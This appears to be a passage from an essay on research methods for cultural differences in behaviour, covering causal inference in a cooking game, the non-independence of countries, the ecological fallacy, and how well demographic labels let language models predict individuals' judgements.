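Suppose 70 per cent of Latino players and 50 per cent of White players believe that the chef on the left should help, and this belief makes a player share 0.2 more onions per soup. The 20-point difference in belief then explains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the 0.10 gap. The other 0.06 might come from another custom, an uneven sample, or something that can look like generosity, such as a belief about the partner or random mistakes.

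The effect of the rule is the hard part to estimate, because generous people may say that everyone should help only because they like helping. The rule would then not be what made them share. An experiment could tell a random half of the players that most people think the left chef should help. This message would change some players' beliefs, and the researchers could measure how much sharing changes as a result. Lonati and colleagues discuss this kind of design as an *instrumental variable*.

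The experiment works only if the message affects sharing through the belief alone, so it would fail if the message also made players feel that the researchers were judging them. Even a successful experiment would show only that the rule can increase sharing. For the rule to explain the gap, it must also be more common among Latino players, and players must have learned it from other people.

A cultural difference in behaviour may also reflect something other than the value researchers had in mind. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Japanese children waited longer than American children, but when the reward was a wrapped gift, the American children waited longer. Japanese families put more emphasis on waiting to eat, and American families on waiting to open presents. An agent that concluded from the marshmallow data that Japanese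 children are more patient would mistake a difference in customs around eating for a difference in general patience.

Other differences come from the test itself. Wen and colleagues report a task in which children had to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to reach a reward. About half of Western children can do this by age 7 or 8. Among children aged 4 to 12 in the Republic of Congo, only 2 per cent of BaYaka foragers and 14 per cent of Bandongo fisher-farmers managed it. But outside the test, the same children turned pipe cleaners into jewellery, decorations and toys. An agent trained on the test would copy the low success rate, and someone might conclude that these children were not inventive.

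Wen and colleagues therefore recommend combining experiments with observation and interviews. For the cooking game, researchers could ask players why they left an onion on the bridge, and watch how the same people help each other elsewhere. This would still be necessary with a larger or more varied sample, because measurement errors can remain even in a study that samples the right populations (*Methods in causal inference. Part 3*).

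Researchers would need to check different alternative explanations in other kinds of study. The obvious ones are congestion for the driving records and, for language models, stereotypes learned before their survey training.

### Why thirty countries may not be thirty pieces of evidence

With 300 players, the two group averages are fairly precise, but there is still only one comparison between cultures. Latino and White Americans differ in many ways, and comparing two groups can't show which of those differences matters. If researchers measured 30 groups and found that more collectivist groups shared more, they could at least rule out explanations that fit only one pair.

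But those 30 groups may not be independent. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) point out that countries are connected by proximity and shared cultural ancestry. Denmark, Norway and Sweden, for example, are neighbours with related languages and a shared history. If all three are individualist and cooperative, a single historical accident may have produced both traits in all of them. Counting them as three separate confirmations exaggerates the evidence that individualism causes cooperation.

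Suppose 30 countries fall into six families, and the countries in each family are identical. The researchers then have only six independent observations. To pass the usual test for statistical significance, a correlation would have to reach about 0.81, rather than the 0.36 or so needed with 30 independent countries. Real countries are not identical, so the right threshold lies somewhere in between.

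Countries that are near each other or have related cultures are not independent samples, an old difficulty often called Galton's problem. In *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025), Claessens recommends statistical models that account for these links. Some critics argue that researchers should not apply such controls by default. In a reply, Claessens and colleagues say that most studies of national differences in values don't try to control for the links.

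Another reply, *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, defends simulations of artificial countries whose traits spread between neighbours or came from shared language ancestry. The true relationship between the traits was known, and the controls that researchers commonly use still left too many false positives. This result holds for worlds like the simulated ones, so researchers have to judge whether their own data arose in a similar way.

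It is reasonable to be cautious about automatically controlling for shared ancestry, because it is one of the main ways that customs reach different countries. Removing every difference between families of countries could therefore remove part of the effect of culture, much as adjusting for political views did in the causal diagram. But without the control, one custom can appear to cause something that a whole family of countries shares for other reasons.

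Relatedness also affects tests of AI models on new countries. A model trained on Norway and Sweden may predict Denmark well because the three countries are alike. A harder test would leave all the Nordic countries, or a whole language family, out of training and check whether the model still predicts how the countries in that group differ from each other.

### What a group label says about a person

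A pattern that holds among groups may not hold among their members. Assuming that it does is called the *ecological fallacy*. *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?* gives this risk as a reason for caution with correlations between countries.

An invented example shows how the two can point in opposite directions. The figures are the share of people who cooperate in an experiment:

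| | Rich people | Poor people | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, where 80% are rich | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Country B, where 20% are rich | 30% | 40% | 38% |

People in the richer country cooperate more on average, but within each country poor people cooperate more than rich people. A model that learned only from the two national averages would wrongly predict that the rich cooperate more in each country.

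A group label can also be right on average but nearly useless for predicting an individual. In the cooking game, guessing each player's group average instead of the overall average would reduce the typical error by only about 2 per cent. Using gender, age, race and politics together would reduce it by about 4 per cent.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn such links from much more data. They combined 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people had given to texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the person, or both.

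The demographic details helped the model predict how people it had seen before would rate new texts. Each person's identification number helped much more, and adding the details to the number made little difference. For people the model had never seen, the details gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The demographic details had mainly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one woman aged 40 to 44 with a certain race and education rated the texts, her description identified her, and the model learned how she rated texts rather than how women of her age usually do. Testing a model on people from its training data can therefore make it seem to have learned about groups when it has memorised individuals.

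*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with a different design. Giving a neural network separate components for different demographic groups did not significantly improve its predictions of which comments people would find toxic.

Demographic groups may still differ in some cases despite these results. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier research found the strongest effects when a text concerns the reader's own identity, such as homophobic comments read by gay people. On most texts, the effects may be too small to help. The two experiments also don't concern generosity, where group labels might be more informative.

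Demographic labels seem more useful for predicting survey answers. A *digital twin* is a model set up to answer questions as one real person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports earlier results from a large American survey, where twins based on interviews scored 0.83 and twins based only on demographic details scored 0.74. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the score to 0.86. The demographic twins did fairly well, but partly because most people answer some of the questions the same way. On economic games, which are closer to the cooking task, even the richer twins scored only 0.66.

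A model given more information about a person may not use it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models simulating specific people were only slightly more accurate when given detailed personal records than when given demographic details alone. Even with the detailed records, their answers were closer to the demographics-only answers than to those of the real people. The models seem to have relied on demographics even when they had better evidence.

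An agent that used an ethnic label to decide how to treat a customer would make the same mistake. Learning from the customer's own behaviour may work better, since Orlikowski and colleagues' model predicted people's judgements much more accurately when it could learn from their earlier ones. In the cooking game, an agent could start by assuming that its partner shares as often as the average player, then adjust as it sees how often the partner actually shares, without needing to know the partner's group.
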